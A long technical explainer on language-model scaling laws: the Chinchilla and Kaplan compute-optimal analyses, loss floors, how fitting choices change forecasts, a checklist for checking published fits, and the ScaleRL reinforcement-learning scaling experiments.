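Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for a given compute budget in three ways. In one, they chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model just enough text to use up the budget. At each budget, the final losses plotted against model size form a U-shaped curve. Loss is higher at the ends because the smallest models can't learn much from their text and the largest have seen too little of it. The lowest point marks the best size for that budget, and across the nine budgets this size grew as C^0.49, where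 C is compute. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer would make both roughly three times larger, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. For the budgets in the Hoffmann paper, the best split is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

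Many large models of the time were far from that. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The next table applies the Hoffmann formula to a hypothetical sweep that keeps the text at 300 billion tokens and grows the model from 2.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The right-hand columns show results for the same compute with the best split between model size and text.

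| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 300 billion tokens | Gain from tenfold | Loss, best split | Gain from tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | 2.17 | – | 2.16 | – |
| 5 × 10^22 | 2.03 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 0.14 |
| 5 × 10^23 | 1.97 | 0.06 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.94 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.07 |

The sweeps start out almost level. By the last row, a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss less than half as much in the fixed-data sweep as it would with the best split. Loss in the fixed-data sweep cannot fall below 1.91, however large the model gets, because the shortage of text alone adds 0.22 to the floor of 1.69. Someone who saw only that sweep could easily mistake 1.91 for the lowest loss that compute can achieve, but with the best split, a developer would reach it with about 1.3 times Gopher's compute.

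Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A wrong exponent is more serious because the error in model size grows with compute. If the best size grows as C^0.50 and a developer follows C^0.73, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the model about five times too large.

"Optimal" here means only the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may do better to train one for longer than this rule suggests.

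### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. Using these mid-run losses makes training on less text look less effective than it is.

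Later work points mostly to other causes. Pearce and Song focus on how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because excluding it gave cleaner trends. The embedding is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it makes up about half the total in a model with around 10 million other parameters. As a small model grows, the counted part therefore grows faster than the whole model, which exaggerates how quickly the best size rises with compute.

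To test this, Pearce and Song started from the Hoffmann formula, excluded embedding parameters from the count and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent for the best model size was 0.74 to 0.78, against Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five models with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding. It stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 when they changed the learning-rate schedule, provided they picked a good learning rate for each model. The trained models are tiny, but their results agree with the simulation.

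*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's experiment and then removed suspected causes one at a time. The exponent began close to 0.88, Kaplan's value before the batch-size correction. Counting the compute in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises), which had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, lowered it to 0.52. This last result used no learning-rate decay, so the schedule mismatch that Hoffmann's team emphasised does not seem to be the main cause.

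Leaving the embedding out of the parameter count also helps to explain why Kaplan's curve appeared to have no floor. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from a formula with a floor of 1.82, using constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a refit of the Hoffmann data. When they left out the embedding and kept to Kaplan's range, a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.069 still fitted these losses well.

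Flaws in a sweep can bias the apparent returns to compute in either direction. Training large models on too little text flattens the loss curve. A warmup that is too long for small models raises the loss at the low-compute end of the sweep, so scaling up looks more effective than it is.

### What the floor means

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets the floor as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. If four continuations of a sentence were equally likely, the best possible model would give each a probability of one quarter, and its loss there would be ln 4 (about 1.39), which more compute could not lower.

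In general, the average loss is the sum of two parts:

loss = entropy of the data + gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones

The second part, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. On this reading, the fitted floor estimates the first part and the power-law term estimates the second. This assumes that a transformer with unlimited size and data would learn the true probabilities. If it would not, some of the floor comes from the method, and a better method could lower it. Pearce and Song also list limitations of the learning algorithm among the possible sources of a floor.

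The best support comes from images small enough for models to get close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues shrank web photographs to 8 × 8 pixels and trained transformers to predict them one colour value at a time. Extrapolating the trend with compute put the floor at 602 units of loss per image, and extrapolating the trend with data put it at 599. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few units of the estimated floor. The excess loss still followed a power law even when it was tiny compared with the floor.

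Nothing comparable exists for language. Even with results from GPT-3, Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of text. Hoffmann's 1.69 is an extrapolation, and the formula predicts a loss of about 1.92 for the largest model the team trained.

The floor is still uncertain for much newer models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. The best model in the same setting, with 512 bytes of context, was Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, at 0.638. The paper repeats its analysis with the assumed floor set at each of these values. About 7 percent of Kimi-K2-Base's loss is still removable if the floor is 0.593, and none is if the floor is 0.638. Nobody has measured the floor, so a forecast of how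 much pretraining can still achieve depends heavily on which value in this range is assumed.

### When loss flattens but performance does not

A model whose loss is close to the floor may still be gaining useful abilities. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to predict 32 × 32 photographs, replaced each model's output layer with a new classifier, and retrained the whole network to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

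By about 10 million parameters, the prediction loss of these models was already close to its estimated floor, but their classification error kept falling as a power law in model size well beyond that point. Models of the same sizes that learned classification from scratch overfitted, meaning they fitted their training examples at the expense of new ones. So the larger models had learned something useful from prediction that the nearly flat loss curve hardly showed.

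The result concerns small images and compares models by size rather than compute, so it doesn't establish how much language benchmark scores would rise as the loss on text nears its floor. It does show that flat loss doesn't always mean flat performance. Total loss can stay almost constant while the excess above the floor shrinks by a large factor, and a task may depend on that excess.

### From loss to benchmark scores

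Forecasting a benchmark score from compute takes two curves, one that predicts loss from compute and one that predicts the score from loss. Pretraining sweeps give good reason to trust the first curve within the measured range, but the second is less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that a model's loss largely predicts how well it will do on other data. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that they had not used for training. The loss on this text depended almost entirely on the model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on, and hardly at all on how long it had trained. In mathematics, Henighan and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on test problems, including ones harder than any in training. Larger models were therefore better at hard problems only because they had reached a lower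 loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla to test their advice, and its results show how uneven the second step can be. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher but was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 2 percent. The benchmark results were as follows.

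| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The same small change in loss corresponds to more than ten points on one benchmark and none on another. Within MMLU, Chinchilla improved on 51 subjects, tied on two and got worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics, so the average would have predicted the change in any one subject poorly. A panel of forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla exceeded that more than a year early.

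Loss can get worse while accuracy improves. On two types of probability problem, Henighan and colleagues found that larger models had higher loss than some smaller ones but answered more problems correctly. This can happen when a model is usually right but very confident when it is wrong.

Other properties hardly change with loss. Hoffmann's team generated 25,000 passages from each model and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a negligible difference.

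### Testing a curve on a much larger run

Chinchilla also tested how well the fit extrapolates. Its compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment, and, as predicted, this smaller model trained on more text beat Gopher.

The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its extra training text may have overlapped with some of the language-modelling tests. They had only two comparable models at that scale and none at intermediate scales. The result supports their advice about splitting a compute budget, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the formula predicts loss.

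Hoffmann's team also ran a smaller test that kept more variables fixed. Using 10^21 FLOP for each, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, following their own advice, and a 4.74-billion-parameter model, following Kaplan's. Both had the same batch size, learning rate and network proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

GPT-3 offers a rough check on Kaplan's curve, because its largest version has more than 100 times as many parameters as any model in Kaplan's sweep. Henighan and colleagues list the trend that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 models, which has an exponent of 0.048, compared with 0.050 for Kaplan's curve. At GPT-3's training compute of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's curve gives a loss of 1.76 and the GPT-3 trend gives 1.73, which is under 2 percent lower. But this compares two fitted curves, and the models also differed in training text and context length,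 differences that Henighan and colleagues estimate could shift the loss by up to about 2 percent. The agreement shows that the slope stayed about the same over a large increase in scale, but not that it would continue to do so.

Small disagreements between methods grow as they are extrapolated further. Hoffmann's three methods imply 20, 20 and 27 billion tokens of training text for a one-billion-parameter model, but 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion for a ten-trillion-parameter model. Hoffmann's team also found that the curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly, so lines fitted to its first, middle and last thirds give different predictions when extended. They suspected that the best large models might be even smaller than they had predicted.

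### One recipe, one curve

Zhao's warning that a fit describes only one family of runs also applies to these sweeps, although some findings carry over to other data. When Hoffmann's team repeated the valley experiment, the best model size grew as C^0.50 on another web collection and C^0.53 on computer code. Slopes and floors can change much more. In Henighan's image experiments, the compute exponent was 0.19 for photographs at 8 × 8 pixels and 0.10 for the same photographs at 32 × 32.

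The choice of data may also change the curve's shape. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces the power law in data to two statistical properties of text. It also cites work by Sorscher and colleagues in which carefully selecting training examples made performance improve faster than a power law.

Even a precise fit to one training recipe can't show how a new recipe would perform. According to the Hoffmann formula, a developer could match Gopher's loss with about a third of its compute by splitting that compute well between model size and training tokens. A sweep that trained every model on 300 billion tokens would not have shown this.

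## Refitting the same data: how fitting choices change the forecast

A scaling forecast can change a good deal without any new training runs, because it also depends on the formula, the choice of runs and the fitting method. In the best-known example, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla formula to much of the data that Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

### The Chinchilla refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the final loss. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs this way. The colour scale had 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

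They excluded five runs that looked like outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The model-size exponent barely changed, but the loss floor rose by 0.12 and the data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366. Rounding was the main one of two reasons the original constants fitted the reconstructed data badly. Hoffmann's paper printed the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits closed nearly nine tenths of the gap in fit.

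The rest came from the fitting program, which stops once its improvements become very small. Hoffmann's team gave it the average error per run instead of the total. That made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the original paper's lead authors has confirmed this.

The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann's team estimated them by bootstrapping, refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs and recording how much the constants varied. The program kept stopping close to where it started, so the constants barely varied. The published interval for the exponent on the best model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit's interval is about 50 times wider, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs.

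The table compares the two curves for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using C = 6ND and the unrounded constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original | Loss, refit | Distance to floor, original | Distance to floor, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.922 | 2.928 | 1.228 | 1.111 |
| 10^21 | 2.297 | 2.306 | 0.604 | 0.488 |
| 10^24 | 1.903 | 1.960 | 0.210 | 0.143 |
| 10^26 | 1.797 | 1.880 | 0.104 | 0.063 |

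Up to 10^21 FLOP, the original and refitted curves differ by less than 0.01 in loss, which is too little to show in the chart's colours. At 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times the largest budget in Hoffmann's valley experiment, their predicted losses are still within 3 percent of each other. But the original curve leaves 47 percent more room for improvement than the refit does.

The refit's estimate of the floor also depends on which runs are included. The five excluded runs had less than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute, and nobody knows why. Including them raises the estimated floor to 1.89 and makes the predicted loss at 10^24 FLOP about 2.00, only 0.11 above the floor. Two percent of the runs therefore move the floor by 0.07, more than twice the bootstrap standard error of 0.03 for the fit without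 them.

### Turning an error in loss into an error in compute

A 3 percent difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because these curves are nearly flat at large budgets. The original curve reaches a loss of 1.903 at 10^24 FLOP, while the refitted curve reaches the same loss at about 17 times as much compute.

The size of this effect depends on how much removable loss is left. If a model's loss is X above the floor and the scaling exponent is g, lowering the loss by a further amount d takes

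(X/(X − d))^(1/g)

times the compute. On the refitted curve, g is 0.178. An error of 0.01 in loss then corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute at 10^24 FLOP and about 2.6 at 10^26. As the curve nears its floor, the factor grows without limit.

A forecast of loss at a given compute budget can be fairly accurate while the forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss is off by a factor of ten or more. The same error affects estimates of compute efficiency at a fixed loss.

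### Many curves fit almost equally well

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected identifiable mistakes, but Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) argue in *Ambiguous Fits* that a forecast can remain ambiguous even without such mistakes. They examine the standard way of fitting a scaling law, which most researchers take from Hoffmann's paper.

1. Choose a formula, usually Hoffmann's, which has five unknown constants: a floor, two coefficients and two exponents.
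2. For a trial set of constants, predict the loss of every run, and subtract the logarithm of the measured loss from the logarithm of the prediction.
3. Convert each difference into a penalty using the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the difference when it is small (here, below 0.001) and in a straight line when it is larger. The average penalty is the fitting error.
4. Lay out a grid of starting values. Hoffmann's grid has five values for the floor, six for each coefficient and five for each exponent, or 4,500 combinations.
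5. From each starting point, run L-BFGS, a local optimiser that keeps adjusting the constants in whatever direction lowers the fitting error until it can make no useful progress.
6. Keep the constants with the lowest fitting error.

A local optimiser can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest one, and running it from many starting points does not show how much better another fit might be. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran it from 3,125 starting points on each of four published sets of training runs, and the fitting errors were between 2 and 180 percent above the true minimum. More starting points did not always help. On the runs behind Meta's Llama 3 model, a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

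The 180 percent figure is less serious than it sounds because the errors themselves are tiny. All of these fits were within 0.00001 of the minimum, which adds at most about one percentage point to the average miss. An analyst who plotted one of these curves through the data would probably see nothing wrong with it.

The second problem, which a perfect optimiser would not fix, is that a curve with a high floor and a large exponent can pass through the measured runs along almost the same path as one with a lower floor and a smaller exponent. Within the range of the data, the differences in floor and exponent nearly cancel out. Beyond that range, the power-law terms shrink and the difference between the floors matters more. The two Chinchilla curves in the table above show this pattern. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when different models fit the same data about equally well.

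To measure how large the effect can be, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial training results between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2 percent random noise. They fitted a power law with a floor twice, starting the optimiser from a different point each time. The two fits had fitting errors within 0.12 percent of each other, and both were within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The researchers deliberately made this a hard case by designing the data so that several different curves would fit it well.

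Their tests on real training runs are more relevant to published forecasts. The four datasets were the following:

- 123 runs from Hoffmann's experiments, up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP
- 133 runs from Llama 3, up to 10^22 FLOP
- 149 runs trained on a public collection of web text called DCLM, up to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP
- 81 runs from Delphi, an open set of models built for scaling research, up to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP

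For each dataset, the researchers searched for constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit. Among those, they looked for the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these two predictions by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

These ranges may be too narrow, because the search could have missed more extreme curves. But some of the spread arises because the standard fit is weak. If its fitting error is well above the minimum, more curves qualify as equally good, and a better optimiser would rule some of them out. The extremes are also the worst cases the data allow, and don't show that a typical forecast misses by this much. Delphi's developers trained seven larger models, using up to 10^23 FLOP, to check their extrapolations. Such runs can show which curve is right, whereas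 a closer fit to the small runs may not.

### What a certified fit adds

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the grid of starting points with branch and bound, which searches the whole space of allowed constants. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses. When each constant is limited to a range, setting them all to their minimum or maximum values then gives the lowest or highest predicted loss for each run.

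If every curve in a box predicts a loss between 2.5 and 2.6 for a run whose measured loss was 2.7, they all miss by at least 0.1. Combining these minimum misses across all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any curve in the box. If a curve already found has a lower error than that, the program discards the whole box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best curve by more than a chosen tolerance.

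The search returns a fit and guarantees how close it is to the best one. A variant finds the highest and lowest predictions at a given compute budget among all curves whose fitting error is close to the minimum. Each end of that range took under a minute to compute for the artificial example, which has three constants. With five constants and a tight tolerance, the calculation exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so they used an ordinary search for the four real datasets.

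The guarantee covers only curves of the chosen form. In the artificial example, the certified range of losses at 3 × 10^23 FLOP is 0.12 to 0.24. But the formula that generated the data has no floor, and at that budget it gives a loss of about 0.045, which is below that range. Every good fit of the standard form therefore overestimated the loss.

The method also treats each measured loss as exact. Changing a run's random seed would slightly change its final loss, which would shift the fitted curve and its range.

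### With or without a floor

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted two formulas, Hoffmann's and the more flexible Farseer, to the same data and got very different floors. In Farseer, the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. The data came from 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code.

| | Hoffmann's formula | Farseer |
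|---|---|---|
| Average error on the 117 runs | 1.03% | 0.82% |
| Error on a larger run, 20 tokens per parameter | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Error on a larger run, 150 tokens per parameter | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Error on a larger run, 424 tokens per parameter | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Floor | 0.2193 | 0.0000008 |

The three larger runs used 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP each, and the best of them reached a loss of 0.254. About 14 percent of that loss is still removable according to Hoffmann's formula, and practically all of it is according to Farseer. The estimates differ this much even though the two formulas' average errors are only 0.2 percentage points apart.

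Farseer's better predictions for the larger runs are evidence in its favour, but those runs used only about twice as much compute as the largest run in the fit, so they are weak evidence about behaviour at a million times the compute. The fitted formula also has an implausible limit. As the model grows without bound, the exponent on the training data shrinks to zero and the predicted loss falls to 0.0000008, even if the model has trained on only a few files of code. A loss that low would mean predicting new code almost perfectly.

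Luo and colleagues defend a loss floor near zero by arguing that a sequence of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a training set, so within that set the preceding tokens fully determine the next one. That is true of the training text, but they measured loss on a separate private codebase, where some unpredictability should remain. This doesn't mean that Hoffmann's 0.2193 is the right figure.

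The two formulas agreed on the more practical question of how many tokens to use per parameter. At the budget of the larger runs, both put the best ratio close to 150, far above the usual 20 for ordinary text. The run at 150 did have the lowest loss of the three.

### Coupled and broken curves

In Hoffmann's formula, a shortage of data costs the same whether the model is large or small. A coupled formula lets model size and data interact. One version raises the sum of their two error terms to a further power:

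L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

This formula reduces to Hoffmann's when γ = 1, and to the one Kaplan and colleagues used for model size and data when E = 0, β = 1 and the other constants have suitable values. Because it includes both, fitting it to the data can help us choose between them.

*Skaling* (2026) compares a coupled formula with Hoffmann's on several sets of runs. On the full set from the original Farseer study, the coupled formula had about half the error within the measured range (0.41 against 0.77), but the two were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions (2.32 against 2.46). When the fit used only an L-shaped selection of those runs, the error on the most distant predictions was 1.57 for the coupled formula and 9.82 for Hoffmann's. The choice of formula therefore mattered far more for these predictions when there were gaps in the data. Even on the full set, where Hoffmann's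 formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, its error was three times as large on the most distant predictions as within the measured range.

Another alternative is a broken power law, whose exponent changes at some level of compute. With both axes logarithmic, it forms two straight lines joined at a bend. The artificial data in *Ambiguous Fits* came from such a curve, with an exponent of 0.47 up to about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 after that. A power law with a floor also flattens on those axes, so it can imitate the bend, but it then forecasts a plateau where the true curve only changes slope once. On the true curve, each tenfold increase in compute past the bend removes 53 percent of the loss, for as long as the second exponent holds.

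Conversely, an analyst who leaves the floor out of the fit can mistake the approach to a real limit for a permanent but gentler slope. A few runs just past the bend aren't enough to distinguish the two, because the curves separate only gradually.

### Which runs go into the fit

Researchers often drop runs before fitting, sometimes for good reasons. Very small models may follow a different trend, and models trained on far too little data can distort the curve. But the choice of runs can largely determine the result. Li and colleagues showed this by refitting three sets of runs: the reconstructed Hoffmann data, an existing public set, and runs from their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

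Fitting only the runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, while fitting only those with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. Dropping all models above roughly 100 million parameters also shifted the predicted ratio substantially. Counting compute exactly instead of using the 6ND approximation made no visible difference.

They also tested using losses from partway through training, which gives many more data points for the same compute. Early measurements reflect the start of training more than the effect of scale, so they tried dropping the first 10, 20 and 50 percent of each run. Including mid-training losses sometimes made the fits more stable and brought them closer to Hoffmann's published law, but this depended on the other choices.

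Another decision is whether to fit every run or only the best one at each budget. A scaling law is supposed to describe well-trained models, so a run with a poor learning rate adds error unrelated to scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. Picking the best settings for each combination of model size and data, instead of for each model size alone, halved the squared error of the prediction.

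The number of settings they tried mattered even more. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one, but it predicted poorly, and it didn't become accurate until they tried 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A team that tunes every size with the same modest effort will therefore tend to leave its smallest models furthest from their best, which exaggerates the benefit of scale much as an overlong warmup does.

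Li and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they got almost the same law from fitting runs at all learning rates as from fitting only the best runs. But their models were mostly larger, and they varied the learning rate over a limited range. In the same tests, using one fixed learning rate for every model changed the law dramatically. Scattered errors at every model size can average out, but a setting that suits large models better than small ones changes the slope of the fitted curve.

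### Error measures and starting points

The way a fit penalises misses determines how much an unusual run influences it. With squared error on the logarithm of the loss, a run whose loss is 70 percent above the curve, like the worst of the five outliers in the Hoffmann data, counts as much as about 11,000 runs that miss by half a percent. With the Huber loss, it counts as much as about 120 such runs.

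Li and colleagues compared squared error, absolute error and two versions of the Huber loss. The fitted laws varied less across these options than they did with most other choices, but the recommended amounts of training data still covered a wide range. Li and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, because it changes the relative weight of the errors and ignores any floor on the loss.

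Hoffmann's valley method has a related weakness, according to work that Mlodozeniec and Frei cite. At each compute budget, it fits a parabola to the U-shaped curve of loss against model size. The true curve isn't a parabola, so the estimated best size can be biased if the tested sizes cover a wide range or aren't centred on the lowest point.

The optimiser's starting point can matter as much as the error measure. Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Hoffmann data starting from Hoffmann's published constants and got nearly the same constants back. That result could be mistaken for a successful replication, but a full grid search found a better fit. On the public set, four of five ways of choosing starting points gave very similar laws. On Li and colleagues' own models, the full grid search often gave the law furthest from Hoffmann's.

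They had even less success with Kaplan's formula. Whatever they changed in the procedure, the fit implied that the best amount of training data was a single token. Kaplan's paper gave few details of its fitting procedure, so they couldn't tell how theirs differed.

### What survives refitting

Short-range forecasts are the most reliable. The two Chinchilla curves agree to within 0.4 percent over the range that contains most of the runs, and both formulas in the code study came within 3.5 percent at about twice the largest compute budget used in the fit. The direction of the trend is also reliable, since every curve fitted to these language and code experiments predicts that loss will keep falling with more compute.

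*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results under various perturbations and found that the broad advice on splitting a budget still holds. The refit strengthened that advice because its corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla, while Hoffmann's original constants implied about 70. The ratio is less certain for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, where the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

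Medium-range gains are less certain. The original Chinchilla curve predicts that loss will fall by 0.106 between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, while the refit predicts a fall of 0.080. A developer would plan differently depending on which figure they used, but both imply slow, continuing progress.

The position of the floor changes with the fit. At 10^24 FLOP, more compute could remove 11 percent of the loss on the original curve, 7 percent on the refit, about 6 percent with the five outliers included, and 100 percent on a curve without a floor. Claims that pretraining is close to a plateau, or far from one, often rest on this percentage, and the runs behind the fit can't determine it.

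### How to check a published fit

Readers often lack the information they need to judge a fit. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code and 17 released their scores or models. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. Most of the 51 did not meaningfully test their law.

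The following checks need only the paper itself and sometimes a calculator.

- Divide the budget in the forecast by that of the largest run in the fit. At a ratio of two or three, the choice of formula may matter little. At 300, curves that fit equally well can disagree by a factor of 100 about the compute needed.
- Look for a test on runs that were larger than any in the fit and played no part in it.
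- Compare the floor with the lowest loss that anyone measured. If the gap is large, the floor is an extrapolation, and the paper should give a range for it.
- See whether the authors tried another formula, such as one without a floor or with a bend. A plateau that appears under only one formula may come from the formula.
- Find out which runs they excluded and whether the conclusion changes when those runs return.
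- Check how they tuned the smallest models. If they used one learning rate throughout, or tried only a handful of settings, the slope may be wrong.
- Compare the confidence interval with the number of runs. Its width shrinks only with the square root of that number, so an interval ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many runs.
- Put the size and data of one published run into the printed formula. If the result doesn't match the reported loss, the constants may have lost too many digits in rounding.
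- Convert any stated error in loss into compute, using the slope of the curve at the forecast budget. An error bar that looks negligible on a loss axis can cover a tenfold range in cost.

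## Reinforcement-learning runs: speed of improvement and height of the ceiling

After pretraining, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, often on problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Because that share has an upper limit, runs can differ in how fast they improve and where they level off.

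### The ScaleRL experiments

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. A GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip, in this case Nvidia's GB200. They note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. That was 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute.

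Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, going through the set many times. A standard training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted the sigmoid described earlier, with R for the pass rate and B for the steepness:

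R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here compute C is measured in GPU-hours, and the fit estimates the ceiling A, the midpoint M and the steepness B. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is about 10 times as much when B is 1.92 and 56 times as much when B is 1.09.

The researchers combined the best options they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. The table gives the fitted constants for some of the ScaleRL runs.

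| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint M (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (14,000-token limit, batch size 768) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 32,000-token limit | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Maths and code together, score on code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Unlike FLOP, GPU-hours include time when chips sit idle. One of the largest gains in speed came from PipelineRL, which schedules work so that some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model. Part of that gain came from reducing idle time, so it would not appear on a chart of performance against FLOP.

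### Changes in speed and changes in ceiling

In Forethought's terms, a smaller M with the same A and B shifts the scaling curve to the left, while a higher A raises its upper limit.

Some choices mainly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues tried three ways of normalising rewards (putting them on a common scale before each update) and got similar results from all three. They also took the finished ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time, such as loss aggregation (how the algorithm averages over responses of different lengths), and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, which is the margin of error the team had estimated by running the same recipe three times.

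To compare speeds, the team then gave all variants the same ceiling and refitted the curves. Replacing ScaleRL's loss function, CISPO, with the older DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs had the same midpoint, the DAPO run would need about 16 percent more compute than the CISPO run to make 90 percent of its total gain.

Numerical precision had a much larger effect on the ceiling in the baseline recipe. The chips that generate attempts and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm relies on the ratio of those probabilities. Calculating the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, in 32-bit precision (FP32) reduces the mismatch. Doing so raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

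Removing FP32 from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt the larger one. The choice of loss function also made little difference within ScaleRL, where CISPO and DAPO had about the same ceiling, although CISPO's was much higher in the baseline recipe. Raising the limit on how strongly one token can influence an update raised DAPO's ceiling up to a point and then lowered it.

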